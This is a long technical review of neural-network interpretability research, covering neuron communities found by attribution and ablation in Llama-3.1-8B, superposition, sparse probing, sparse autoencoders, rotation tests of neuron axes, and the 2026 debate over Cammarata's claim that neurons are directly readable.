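They then added noise to the best-scoring 10% of groups in the last four layers, about 3% of all the groups in the model, and its answers became no better than guesses. Noise in the same number of individually chosen neurons did less harm, which they take as a sign that the neurons in a group cooperate. But they did not test randomly chosen groups, so disturbing any whole group might have had a similar effect. The evaluation also relied on human categories of function, which they concede may not suit transformers.

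Pochinkov and colleagues found a weaker match between neuron groups and kinds of text in Mistral 7B. They grouped neurons with similar input weights, since such neurons tend to activate together, and checked whether the neurons selected for one kind of text fell into few groups. The selected neurons were somewhat concentrated in the first and last layers, but less so in the middle. The overlaps between neurons selected for different texts were also similar in the trained model and in an untrained copy with random weights, so some of that pattern must come from similarities between the texts rather than from anything the model learned.

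Two other methods let a group extend over many layers. Yu and colleagues divide neurons and texts into modules at the same time, so that the neurons in a module are especially active on its texts. Their program maximises

score = average activation within modules × balance

where balance is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, and a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. Without the second factor, one huge module and many tiny ones could win. Two modules of sizes 1,000 and 10 have a balance of only 19.8, compared with 505 for two equal modules with the same total. With five modules in a Qwen2.5 model of 3 billion parameters, the program scored 56.9 and the best standard clustering method 34.6. However, the standard methods weren't trying to maximise this score.

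Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrowed independent component analysis from brain imaging. This method treats the recorded activity as a mixture of statistically independent signals and identifies the neurons that carry each one. The neurons here are axes of the MLP's output. The researchers extracted ten template patterns from each model and searched new texts for patterns whose overlap (IoU) with a template was above 0.2. Their counts add up to 2,716 matches in GPT-2 but only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B, a much larger model. The researchers suspect that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten components are too few. The patterns may also not recur in ChatGLM3-6B.

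They report that masking certain patterns, usually containing less than 2% of the neurons, badly impaired the models. Masking tests for causal effects, but only after the neurons have been grouped. A method that links neurons by activity will group two neurons that are active together on millions of texts, even if neither affects what the model predicts.

### From attributions to communities

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, which appeared in November 2026, Igor Shilov and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire instead linked neurons that repeatedly *influence* predictions together. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, half of them from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical web pages. They scored every MLP neuron at the last token of each prompt:

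score = | *h* × ∂ log *p*(*ŷ*) / ∂*h* |

Here *h* is the neuron's activation and *p*(*ŷ*) is the probability of the model's most likely next token. This is a plain gradient score, which takes much less computation than integrated gradients. For each prompt, they kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They left out the last two layers because influence there is spread over more neurons.

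Shilov and colleagues then counted, for each pair of neurons, the prompts on which both made the top five. Neurons that are often in the top five will often coincide by chance, so they converted each count into a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the count is above the number expected from the two neurons' separate frequencies. Suppose two neurons each make the top five on 100,000 of the ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would coincide on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. A count of 1,300 therefore gives a z-score of 300/32, or about 9.4. For two neurons that each make the top five on a million prompts, chance would produce 100,000 coincidences. Two neurons were linked if they coincided at least five times with a z-score of at least 8, and the z-score became the weight of the link. MoEfication's weights have no such correction,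 so a neuron that is often strongly active gets heavy links to many others.

They used the Leiden algorithm to divide the graph into groups. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, designed it to fix a defect in the popular Louvain algorithm. In their tests, up to 16% of the communities Louvain found had members with no path of links between them. Leiden guarantees that every community is connected.

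The version that Shilov and colleagues used scores a community by the total weight of its links minus a fixed penalty, *γ*, for every pair of members. Suppose neuron A has links of weight 100 to both B and C, while the link between B and C has a weight of 10. If *γ* is 32, all three together score 210 − 3 × 32 = 114, and A and B alone score 100 − 32 = 68, so the three form one community. If *γ* is 64, the scores are 18 and 36, and C drops out. A higher *γ* gives smaller, more strongly linked groups. No single value suits every behaviour, so the researchers ran the algorithm with six values between 32 and 1,024 and pooled the results. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which were in the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

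Human choices still influence the search. Shilov and colleagues added about half a million prompts aimed at behaviours they expected to depend on few neurons, including grammatical words in four European languages, computer code and quiz answers.

### Three ablation tests

A community at this point is only a candidate. Shilov and colleagues tested the candidates on a further ten million prompts, measuring how far an ablation shifts the model's prediction by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

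*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*t*) ln [*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)]

where *p*(*t*) is the probability of token *t* in the intact model, *q*(*t*) is its probability after the ablation, and the sum covers all tokens. Take a case with two possible tokens, where the intact model gives one of them a probability of 0.9. If ablation lowers this to 0.7, the divergence is 0.12. If it lowers it to 0.3, the divergence is 0.79.

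For a prompt, a community *C* and a set *S* of the layers that *C* occupies, there are three tests:

| Test | Measure | MLP neurons set to zero in *S* | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| community necessity | *D*(*p* ‖ *p* without *C*) | the community | at least 0.7 |
| sufficiency | *D*(*p* ‖ *p* with *C* kept) | all except the community and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
| layer necessity | *D*(*p* ‖ *p* without *S*) | all except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

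The third test guards against groups that look sufficient only because the MLP neurons in the tested layers contribute nothing to the prediction. In such layers, a researcher can remove nearly all the neurons, keep any handful, and get the same prediction. A community explains a prompt only if it passes all three tests within the same layers.

"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here, because the attention heads, the MLP blocks in all other layers and the whole computation at earlier tokens run as usual. The program also tests every run of consecutive entries in the community's list of layers, so a community with six layers has 21 chances to pass.

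### Six neurons for "an"

One community makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end in "an". Shilov and colleagues then drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them, to find out how often its neurons matter when "an" appears. They focused on six of its neurons, one in each of six layers between layer 2 and layer 14. These layers also have four always-on neurons, which stayed on in every test.

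| MLP neurons removed in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| the six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| all except the four always-on | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| all except the six and the four always-on | 0.053 | 0.08 |

For scale, the divergence would be about 5 if a token's probability fell from 100% to 0.7%. Removing the six neurons changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons hardly changed most predictions. The six are therefore close to necessary and sufficient within their layers, which contain 86,016 MLP neurons in total.

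Oddly, removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything. Perhaps some of the other neurons make words that don't fit after "an" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them. Removing the six did little harm in set expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model can presumably rely on the rest of the phrase.

MoEfication could not have found this community, because it groups neurons one layer at a time and the six neurons are all in different layers.

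### How much each member matters

The six neurons give a measured version of the three voters in the earlier example, where zeroing any one neuron changed nothing. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community passes, kept only the community and the always-on neurons in the six layers, and tried all 64 combinations of members. The table shows some of the results, with the neurons named by layer and number:

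| Members kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| all except L14/N11888 and L5/N3846 | 0.65 |
| all except those two and L12/N14182 | 2.20 |
| only L5/N3846 and L12/N14182 | about 0.2 |
| only L14/N11888 | 0.68 |
| only L14/N11888 and L5/N3846 | 0.07 |
| none | 4.56 |

L14/N11888 alone produces most of the community's effect, yet the other neurons in the community can produce the full effect without it. In an ordinary ablation, components anywhere in the model could compensate for the loss of one neuron. Here the MLP neurons outside the community in these layers were already off, so much of the redundancy must lie within the community. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", though the neurons contribute unequally.

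Another community copies names from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model predicts "Delta" when the file comes up again. Without the community's seven neurons, it predicts "location". Removing one of the seven, L23/N6134, raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Both communities pass the same tests as groups, but only this one depends on a single neuron, so showing that a group is necessary does not show whether any one of its neurons is. The copying neurons may work with attention heads known to copy text, but the researchers did not test this.

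### Coverage

The communities explain at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. On 8.7% of prompts a single community explains four or more layers at once, and on 3.3% it explains twelve or more. The model has 32 layers, so even a community that explains twelve covers only part of the computation behind a prediction. With a limit of 16 neurons per community instead of 128, the communities still explain at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

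Some coverage would arise by chance, since there are thousands of communities and each can pass the tests in many ways. In a separate run with one million discovery prompts, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping every community's size and layers the same. The real communities explained 9.94% of prompts, and the shuffled ones explained 2.91%, more than a quarter as many. The shuffled communities may explain this many because a single powerful neuron can sometimes pass all three tests in its own layer, whatever other neurons it is grouped with.

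The same run also compared ways of choosing the top five neurons, which bears on the older groupings by co-activation. When the researchers scored neurons only by how active they were, coverage fell to between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled communities. Scoring by gradients alone gave 6.3%. These searches differ from MoEfication in several respects, and the tests measured influence on the next token, which favours gradients. Even so, strong activity on the same prompts proved a poor guide to which neurons produce a prediction together.

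### Common phrases and suppressed words

To survey what the communities do, Shilov and colleagues gave a language model up to 100 prompts for each of 5,281 communities, along with the predictions before and after removing the community. The language model then sorted the communities into human-written classes. The percentages in the last column are shares of the prompts that these communities explain, not of all prompts.

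| Class | Example | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| common phrases | "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| token suppression | making "fraction" less likely | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| formatting | closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| topic | football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| completing part of a word | finishing a split name | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| retrieval and computation | multiplication | 3.7% | 2.9% |
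| grammar | a vowel after "an" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| other | no clear pattern | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Few people would have thought to look for a neuron group that suppresses the word "fraction". Grammar has few communities, but each applies to many prompts, so the number of communities alone understates its importance, while counting only prompts would hide how many small groups serve a single phrase. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be wrong or too broad, citing errors that Huang and colleagues found in automatic neuron descriptions.

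Some communities span several of the categories people would have used. One community of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 supports multiplication in simple problems such as "2\*8=", in finding the prime factors of 799, and in converting kilometres to miles. Someone who began by searching for "unit conversion" neurons might have found many of the same ones and named them too narrowly.

### What the search can miss

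The method examines only the last token. To answer "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers where they appear and others may combine them at the equals sign, but the method can find only the latter. Unlike LAPE, which can assign one neuron to several languages, the Leiden algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one community at each value of *γ*. A neuron that serves two behaviours therefore has to be grouped with one of them. Pooling six sets of communities only partly relaxes this restriction.

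Shilov and colleagues stress that 10.3% is not an upper limit. The method may miss a behaviour that depends on a few neurons because the ten million prompts contain too few examples of it, because the gradient scores its neurons poorly, or because the algorithm splits them up. The figure also comes from only one model and one mixture of texts.

The predominance of phrases and grammar is hard to interpret for the same reason. Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model dedicates neurons to frequent computations that need an exact answer, because this protects those computations from interference. But frequent behaviours leave more coincidences in the graph, so the method would find them more easily even if rarer behaviours were just as concentrated.

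## Directions spread over many neurons

A layer can represent a concept even if no single neuron isolates it. Suppose two neurons respond to two concepts, A and B, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0):

*n*₁ = A + B

*n*₂ = A − B

| Concepts present | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₁ + *n*₂ | *n*₁ − *n*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| only B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

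The first neuron is active for either concept. The second is positive for A alone, negative for B alone and zero when both are present, so neither "A" nor "B" is a good label for it. But the sum of the two neurons is always 2A and the difference is 2B. Each concept has its own direction, at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. The next layer takes weighted sums of all the neurons, so it can use these directions as easily as it can use single neurons.

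The example works only because *n*₂ can be negative, as the activation of a gated neuron can be. With ReLU, *n*₂ would be 0 when only B is present, so the sum would be 1 instead of 0.

In the language models below, a neuron is a hidden value of an MLP block, except in the last study, which tests the axes of the residual stream. In the vision networks, a neuron is a channel.

### Superposition and other causes of polysemanticity

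Both neurons in the example are polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the layer has as many neurons as concepts. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term only for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each concept in the example its own neuron. If the two neurons represented three concepts, no rotation could do this, because there would still be only two axes.

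In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, a later layer can read each feature by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. If the first two are present, each with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their strength. If all three are present at that strength, they cancel and every reading is zero. These errors are called *interference*.

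The amount of interference depends on how sparse the features are. If each of the three features is present in half of all inputs, independently of the others, at least two occur together in 50% of inputs. That falls to 0.03% if each is present in only 1% of inputs, so a network can then represent the third feature with almost no interference.

Neurons can also be polysemantic when superposition is impossible. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained with only one neuron active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons still responded to several features. The paper explains why using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on for one feature, the model can predict that feature's token with certainty,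 but otherwise it has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron.

A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition, and Cammarata disputes even the standard examples. The theoretical case for superposition is stronger. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines two bodies of theory. The first shows that networks trained to classify recover the underlying features up to a linear mixing, like the mixing of A and B above. The second, compressed sensing, gives conditions under which a program can recover a long list of numbers, most of them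 zero, from a shorter list.

### Sparse probing

An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success doesn't show how many neurons represent the concept. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited the probe to *k* neurons and varied *k* from 1 to 256. They tested more than 100 features, such as the language of a text or the tense of a verb, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

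The hard part is choosing the neurons, because a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. For small *k*, Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the feature, then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among them. For larger *k*, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, retrained on these and repeated the process.

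Their clearest example of superposition is the phrase "social security", which means something different from its two words separately. They found three neurons in one layer that are active on the phrase and mostly inactive when either word appears without the other. Each is also active on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

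Phrases are well suited to superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so their features never coincide and cause the worst interference. In an idealised model of phrase detection by superposition, neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found further evidence of superposition in this combination, which appeared mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

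One of these early neurons also shows how misleading top examples can be. It responds to "prime factors" and many other things, but in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Other features seem to have a neuron of their own, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron is active on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Other neurons are active on French text. Zeroing one of these raised the loss on French by 8% on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. Gurnee and colleagues caution that they cannot prove any neuron has only one meaning, because it could also respond to something very rare.

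Superposition is only one possible reason for a probe to do badly with one neuron and well with three. A model without superposition might have separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer", which identify living female soccer players only in combination. A broad category such as "athlete" could also be the union of several neurons, each for one sport. For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues had better evidence of superposition than a probe's accuracy alone, because they also checked what else activates the three neurons.

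### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse probing needs labelled examples of every concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of directions without labels. In Bricken and colleagues' version, the *encoder* turns the vector of activations *x* into a list of strengths, one for each item:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *b*ₑ)

The *dictionary* holds a direction *d*ᵢ of length 1 for each item *i*, and the SAE rebuilds the activations as

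*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Here *W*ₑ is a matrix of learned weights, and *b* and *b*ₑ are learned constants. Training minimises

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is an L1 penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. Unlike a rotation, an SAE can have more directions than the layer has neurons.

The penalty can lead an SAE to find A and B in the two-neuron example. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 1). A dictionary of the neurons' axes needs two items with strength 1, for a total of 2, while a dictionary with a direction for A needs one item with strength 1.41. When both concepts are present, the activations are (2, 0), and the neurons' axes have the lower total, 2 compared with 2.83 for the directions of A and B. With perfect reconstruction, the concept directions have the lower penalty overall only if A and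 B occur together in less than about 41% of the inputs that contain either. The method therefore assumes that concepts seldom occur together.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 items, or *features*, and they studied one with 4,096 in most detail. The language model Claude described the features and then predicted their activations from the descriptions. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

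They also tested effects on the output by giving Claude a description of the texts that activate a feature or neuron and asking whether that feature or neuron makes a given token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing. SAE training uses no information about a feature's effect on the output, so this result is hard to dismiss as a product of that training. But it comes from one very small model, and Arora and colleagues later found that neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B could be about as small as SAE circuits.

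### Neurons against directions in vision

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, a vision network, with the *principal components* of its activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all those before it. The most important components gave a more complete account of the network than the most important neurons on two measures, and people in a user study found them significantly more interpretable.

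The advantage of principal components is evidence that AlexNet spreads information over many neurons, as in the example of A and B. It isn't evidence that the network has more features than neurons, because principal components are always at right angles to each other, so a layer cannot have more of them than it has neurons.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024, revised March 2026) ran a larger test with 481 participants in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activate a unit, nine contrasting images and two new ones. Participants had to pick the new image that shared a pattern with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time. The task is easier when the pattern is more coherent.

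The researchers compared 80 neurons in each of two networks with 80 learned directions. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activate it most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activity on those images, and used the direction that was most often the strongest. They learned the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds activations as sums of patterns without negative numbers, so the study didn't test SAEs.

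| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, contrasting images matched by subject | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrasting images matched by subject | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The matched version addresses a flaw in the original task. If all the contrasting images show monkeys, a participant can choose the picture without a monkey and never identify the pattern. Colin and colleagues removed most of these shortcuts, though they suspect some remained, and the gap grew.

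The learned directions also affected the networks' decisions about as much as the neurons did, as estimated from gradients. The advantage was moderate, however, since participants recognised the neurons' patterns in over three-quarters of the trials. The task also used only images that activate a unit strongly, so, like labels based on top examples, it doesn't account for weaker activations.

The choice of unit changed the comparison between the two networks. ResNet50 and VGG16 did about equally well on neurons, but ResNet50 did better on learned directions. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50. They measured how concentrated each learned direction is with

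concentration = (√*p* − ‖*d*‖₁/‖*d*‖₂) / (√*p* − 1)

where *p* is the number of neurons, ‖*d*‖₁ the sum of the direction's weights and ‖*d*‖₂ its length. The score is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for equal weights on all of them. ResNet50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 0.45. In a layer of 512 neurons, these scores would correspond to equal weights on about 195 and 166 neurons, so the directions were widely spread in both networks. The difference fits the explanation, but a widely spread direction doesn't require superposition, as principal components demonstrate.

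### Errors, splitting and random networks

The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can affect the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text, compared with setting the activations to zero. The dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution, and one of the largest dictionaries preserved 94.5%. The remainder is probably harder to explain than these figures suggest, because the researchers expect many rare features that each add little.

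Larger dictionaries also contain different features. With 512 items, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 items there were three such features, one each for letters, digits and strings that encode ordinary text, and with 16,384 there were many more. Bricken and colleagues call this *feature splitting*. They suggest that a small dictionary summarises a finer set of true features, which would make the exact dictionary size less important.

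Some splitting may come from the penalty instead. In the example of A and B, describing the activations (2, 0) with both concept directions requires strengths that add up to 2.83, while a third item along the first neuron's axis requires a strength of only 2. An SAE with room for three items can therefore reduce its penalty by learning "A without B", "B without A" and "A with B". It would then have three features for data produced by two concepts, so the number of SAE features is not a reliable count of the network's concepts.

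The most serious doubt is about how researchers judge the features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. A language model described a sample of the features, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activate the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's input vector with new random noise every time the token appeared.

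A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and even a random network responds differently to different words. Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar result when they shuffled their model's weights, with many single-word features and others they couldn't interpret.

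Trained networks have richer features than random ones, but the usual description scores don't always show the difference. Researchers score neuron descriptions in similar ways, so they need to compare those scores with scores from a random network too. Tests of a feature's effect are more informative, because a random network makes no useful predictions for an ablation to disrupt.

### Shared words counted as shared concepts

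If a neuron is active on "bank" in a sentence about loans and in another about a river, a researcher may count it as evidence that the network has packed two concepts together. The neuron may simply respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured this effect in nine language models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They took 407 ambiguous words from a collection of text in which people had marked the meaning of each word, and compared the MLP activations for four kinds of sentence pair:

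| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both financial | "bank" (financial) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

In every model, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for synonyms. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa divide this difference by the difference in similarity between the same word with the same meaning and unrelated words, which gives 0.45 for this model. The ratio would be zero if word form and meaning contributed equally.

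In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. For the vectors that represent words at the input, it was between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the model. This looks more like an input signal that fades as the model computes the meaning than a separate effect in the MLP. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect is not just inherited from the input vectors, but their own criterion for a separate effect was a higher ratio in the MLP than in those vectors.

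SAEs don't remove the problem. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the features active on these words responded about equally to both meanings, and a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same result. Some of these features may not be word detectors. One responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, which is too broad for a word detector.

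Among neurons that a standard measure flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word. The test used only ambiguous words, so the share in ordinary text is probably lower. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the measure for neurons that reliably detect a word, 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 were no longer flagged, which they consider a conservative estimate. Shared words inflate measures of superposition, but they don't explain most of the neurons that appear polysemantic.

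### The rotation test

Researchers can test whether a network's own axes are special by rotating them. A rotation changes every neuron into a mixture of neurons but keeps all the distances between inputs. In the example of A and B, "only A" is the point (1, 1) and "only B" is (1, −1), which are 2 apart. A clockwise rotation by 45 degrees moves them to (1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). They are still 2 apart, but each axis now stands for one concept. If axes match concepts equally well, on average, after a random rotation, the original axes are no better than any others.

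When Bau and colleagues developed Network Dissection, the default assumption was that single units would be no more interpretable than random combinations of units, as an earlier study had found in vision networks. Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the number of distinct detectors fell by 80%, as noted earlier. The number declined gradually as they increased the angle. The rotation destroyed no information, since the next layer could reverse it and produce the same output. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports a significant drop in two networks.

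Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, traced the effect to the nonlinearity. They proved that reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number are the only kinds of linear change before a ReLU that can be replaced by a matching change after it. Rotations generally do neither, so the neurons' axes should be special only where a ReLU acts on them.

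They tested this on three image networks. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in a normal ResNet-50. The number stayed the same in a version without the ReLU at the layer's output, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity there. The networks without the ReLU started with far fewer interpretable units, so the number had less room to fall, but that cannot explain the rise in ConvNeXt.

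The test compares a network's axes with typical directions, so it does not rule out better directions. Dey and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the drop that Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet. Principal components also come from rotating the neurons' axes, but that rotation is chosen to follow the variation in the data.

### Hidden-state axes in 12 language models

Nothing in a transformer's architecture singles out the axes of the residual stream, but training could make them special. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, November 2026) tested this in 12 models from six families, including GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The paper calls these axes "units", and it did not test MLP neurons.

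They compared each model with a target, such as another language model:

1. Record the activity of both on the same sentences.
2. For each unit of the target, use some of the sentences to find the one axis of the model that correlates with it most, whether positively or negatively.
3. Measure the correlation of each matched pair on other sentences, and average over the target's units.
4. Repeat after randomly rotating the model's axes.

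A second kind of target was the activity of small regions of the human brain, recorded with a scanner while people read the same sentences.

| Target | Native axes | Rotated axes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 | 8% |
| brain, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 | 17% |
| brain, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 | 27% |

The differences are small, but all 12 comparisons in each row show a fall. The correlations with the brain are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the most reliable brain regions, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.089 in one experiment and 0.131 in the other. The native axes were also better than rotated ones at matching linguistic features, including grammatical correctness and ratings of how pleasant a word's meaning is.

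De Varda and colleagues then trained a rotation to match each target as well as possible and tested it on new data. The trained rotation beat the native axes for every model and target. With a wider selection of brain regions, the scores in the first experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the second experiment, they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the native axes scored about a third of the way from random to best. The gap between the native axes and the best rotation was larger for the other targets. De Varda and colleagues call such axes "partially canonical".

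The best rotation is an upper bound and not a fair comparison for the native axes, because the researchers trained it on the target, while the native axes came from ordinary language training. A single rotation worked about as well for all 16 linguistic tasks as a separate one for each. But the tasks involve only 23 quantities, and even the smallest models tested have 768 axes, so the result doesn't show that one rotation could give every concept in a model its own axis.

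Training seems to produce most of the effect. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed and the order of their training data. The advantage of native axes over rotated ones averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 by the end. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from diagonal directions.

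MLP neurons could also be involved, since an axis of the stream that receives most of its input from a few neurons may respond to the same things they do. De Varda and colleagues leave this for future work. Few MLP neurons in GPT-2 passed the earlier test for universality, which also used a rotated baseline. But that test required a close match for each neuron, whereas the axes count as partially canonical if they have even a small advantage on average.

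## The 2026 dispute over reading neurons directly

Much of the work on learned directions assumes that neurons are too tangled to read one by one. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire rejected that belief in a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to spread it as a co-author of *Zoom In*, the 2020 article behind the standard examples of mixed neurons. The essay drew attention well outside the field. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire. In November, Goodfire and the Anthropic Fellows Program each published experiments in favour of neurons, and several critics replied.

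In the vision networks below, a neuron is a whole channel. In the language models, it is a hidden value of an MLP block.

### Cammarata's working hypothesis

Cammarata describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a "working hypothesis". He thinks researchers gave up on neurons because a few famous examples persuaded them that a network combines unrelated concepts in one neuron when it runs out of room. If it did, which concepts share a neuron would be almost arbitrary, and nobody could learn much by studying it. Researchers would first have to separate the concepts with a second model, such as an SAE.

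His main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Early researchers found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made those layers look worse than they were. Engineers have since changed the design of such networks to help deep layers learn. When he applied these changes to InceptionV1, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

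If that is right, the mess in the last layer was a failure of one old design, not a general property of neural networks. But the figure depends on what counts as easy to interpret. Gale and colleagues' monarch butterfly unit would also have seemed easy to interpret before they checked its weaker activations.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will put more unrelated things into each neuron. He reports that the smaller networks had broader neurons instead. For example, a smaller network had one car neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars.

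The Chinese journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes a harsher test from Nick Cammarata's essay. Cammarata shrank an early layer of InceptionV1, one that signals cannot bypass, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were still readable, but each responded to a wider range of patterns. One responded to curves and rings in general, and replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

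This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy networks, superposition arose for features that were absent from most inputs. Curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph, so someone who accepts superposition would also expect a tiny layer to merge them. The experiment with cars is more relevant, since most photographs contain no car. Shrinking a layer that represents many rare, unrelated features would be an even better test.

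### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous mixed neuron is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had studied it with feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an artificial image to activate the unit as strongly as possible. According to 高, Cammarata thinks the program took shortcuts, adding whiskers and fur because the training images contain so many cats and dogs, and that this led researchers to mistake the unit for an animal detector.

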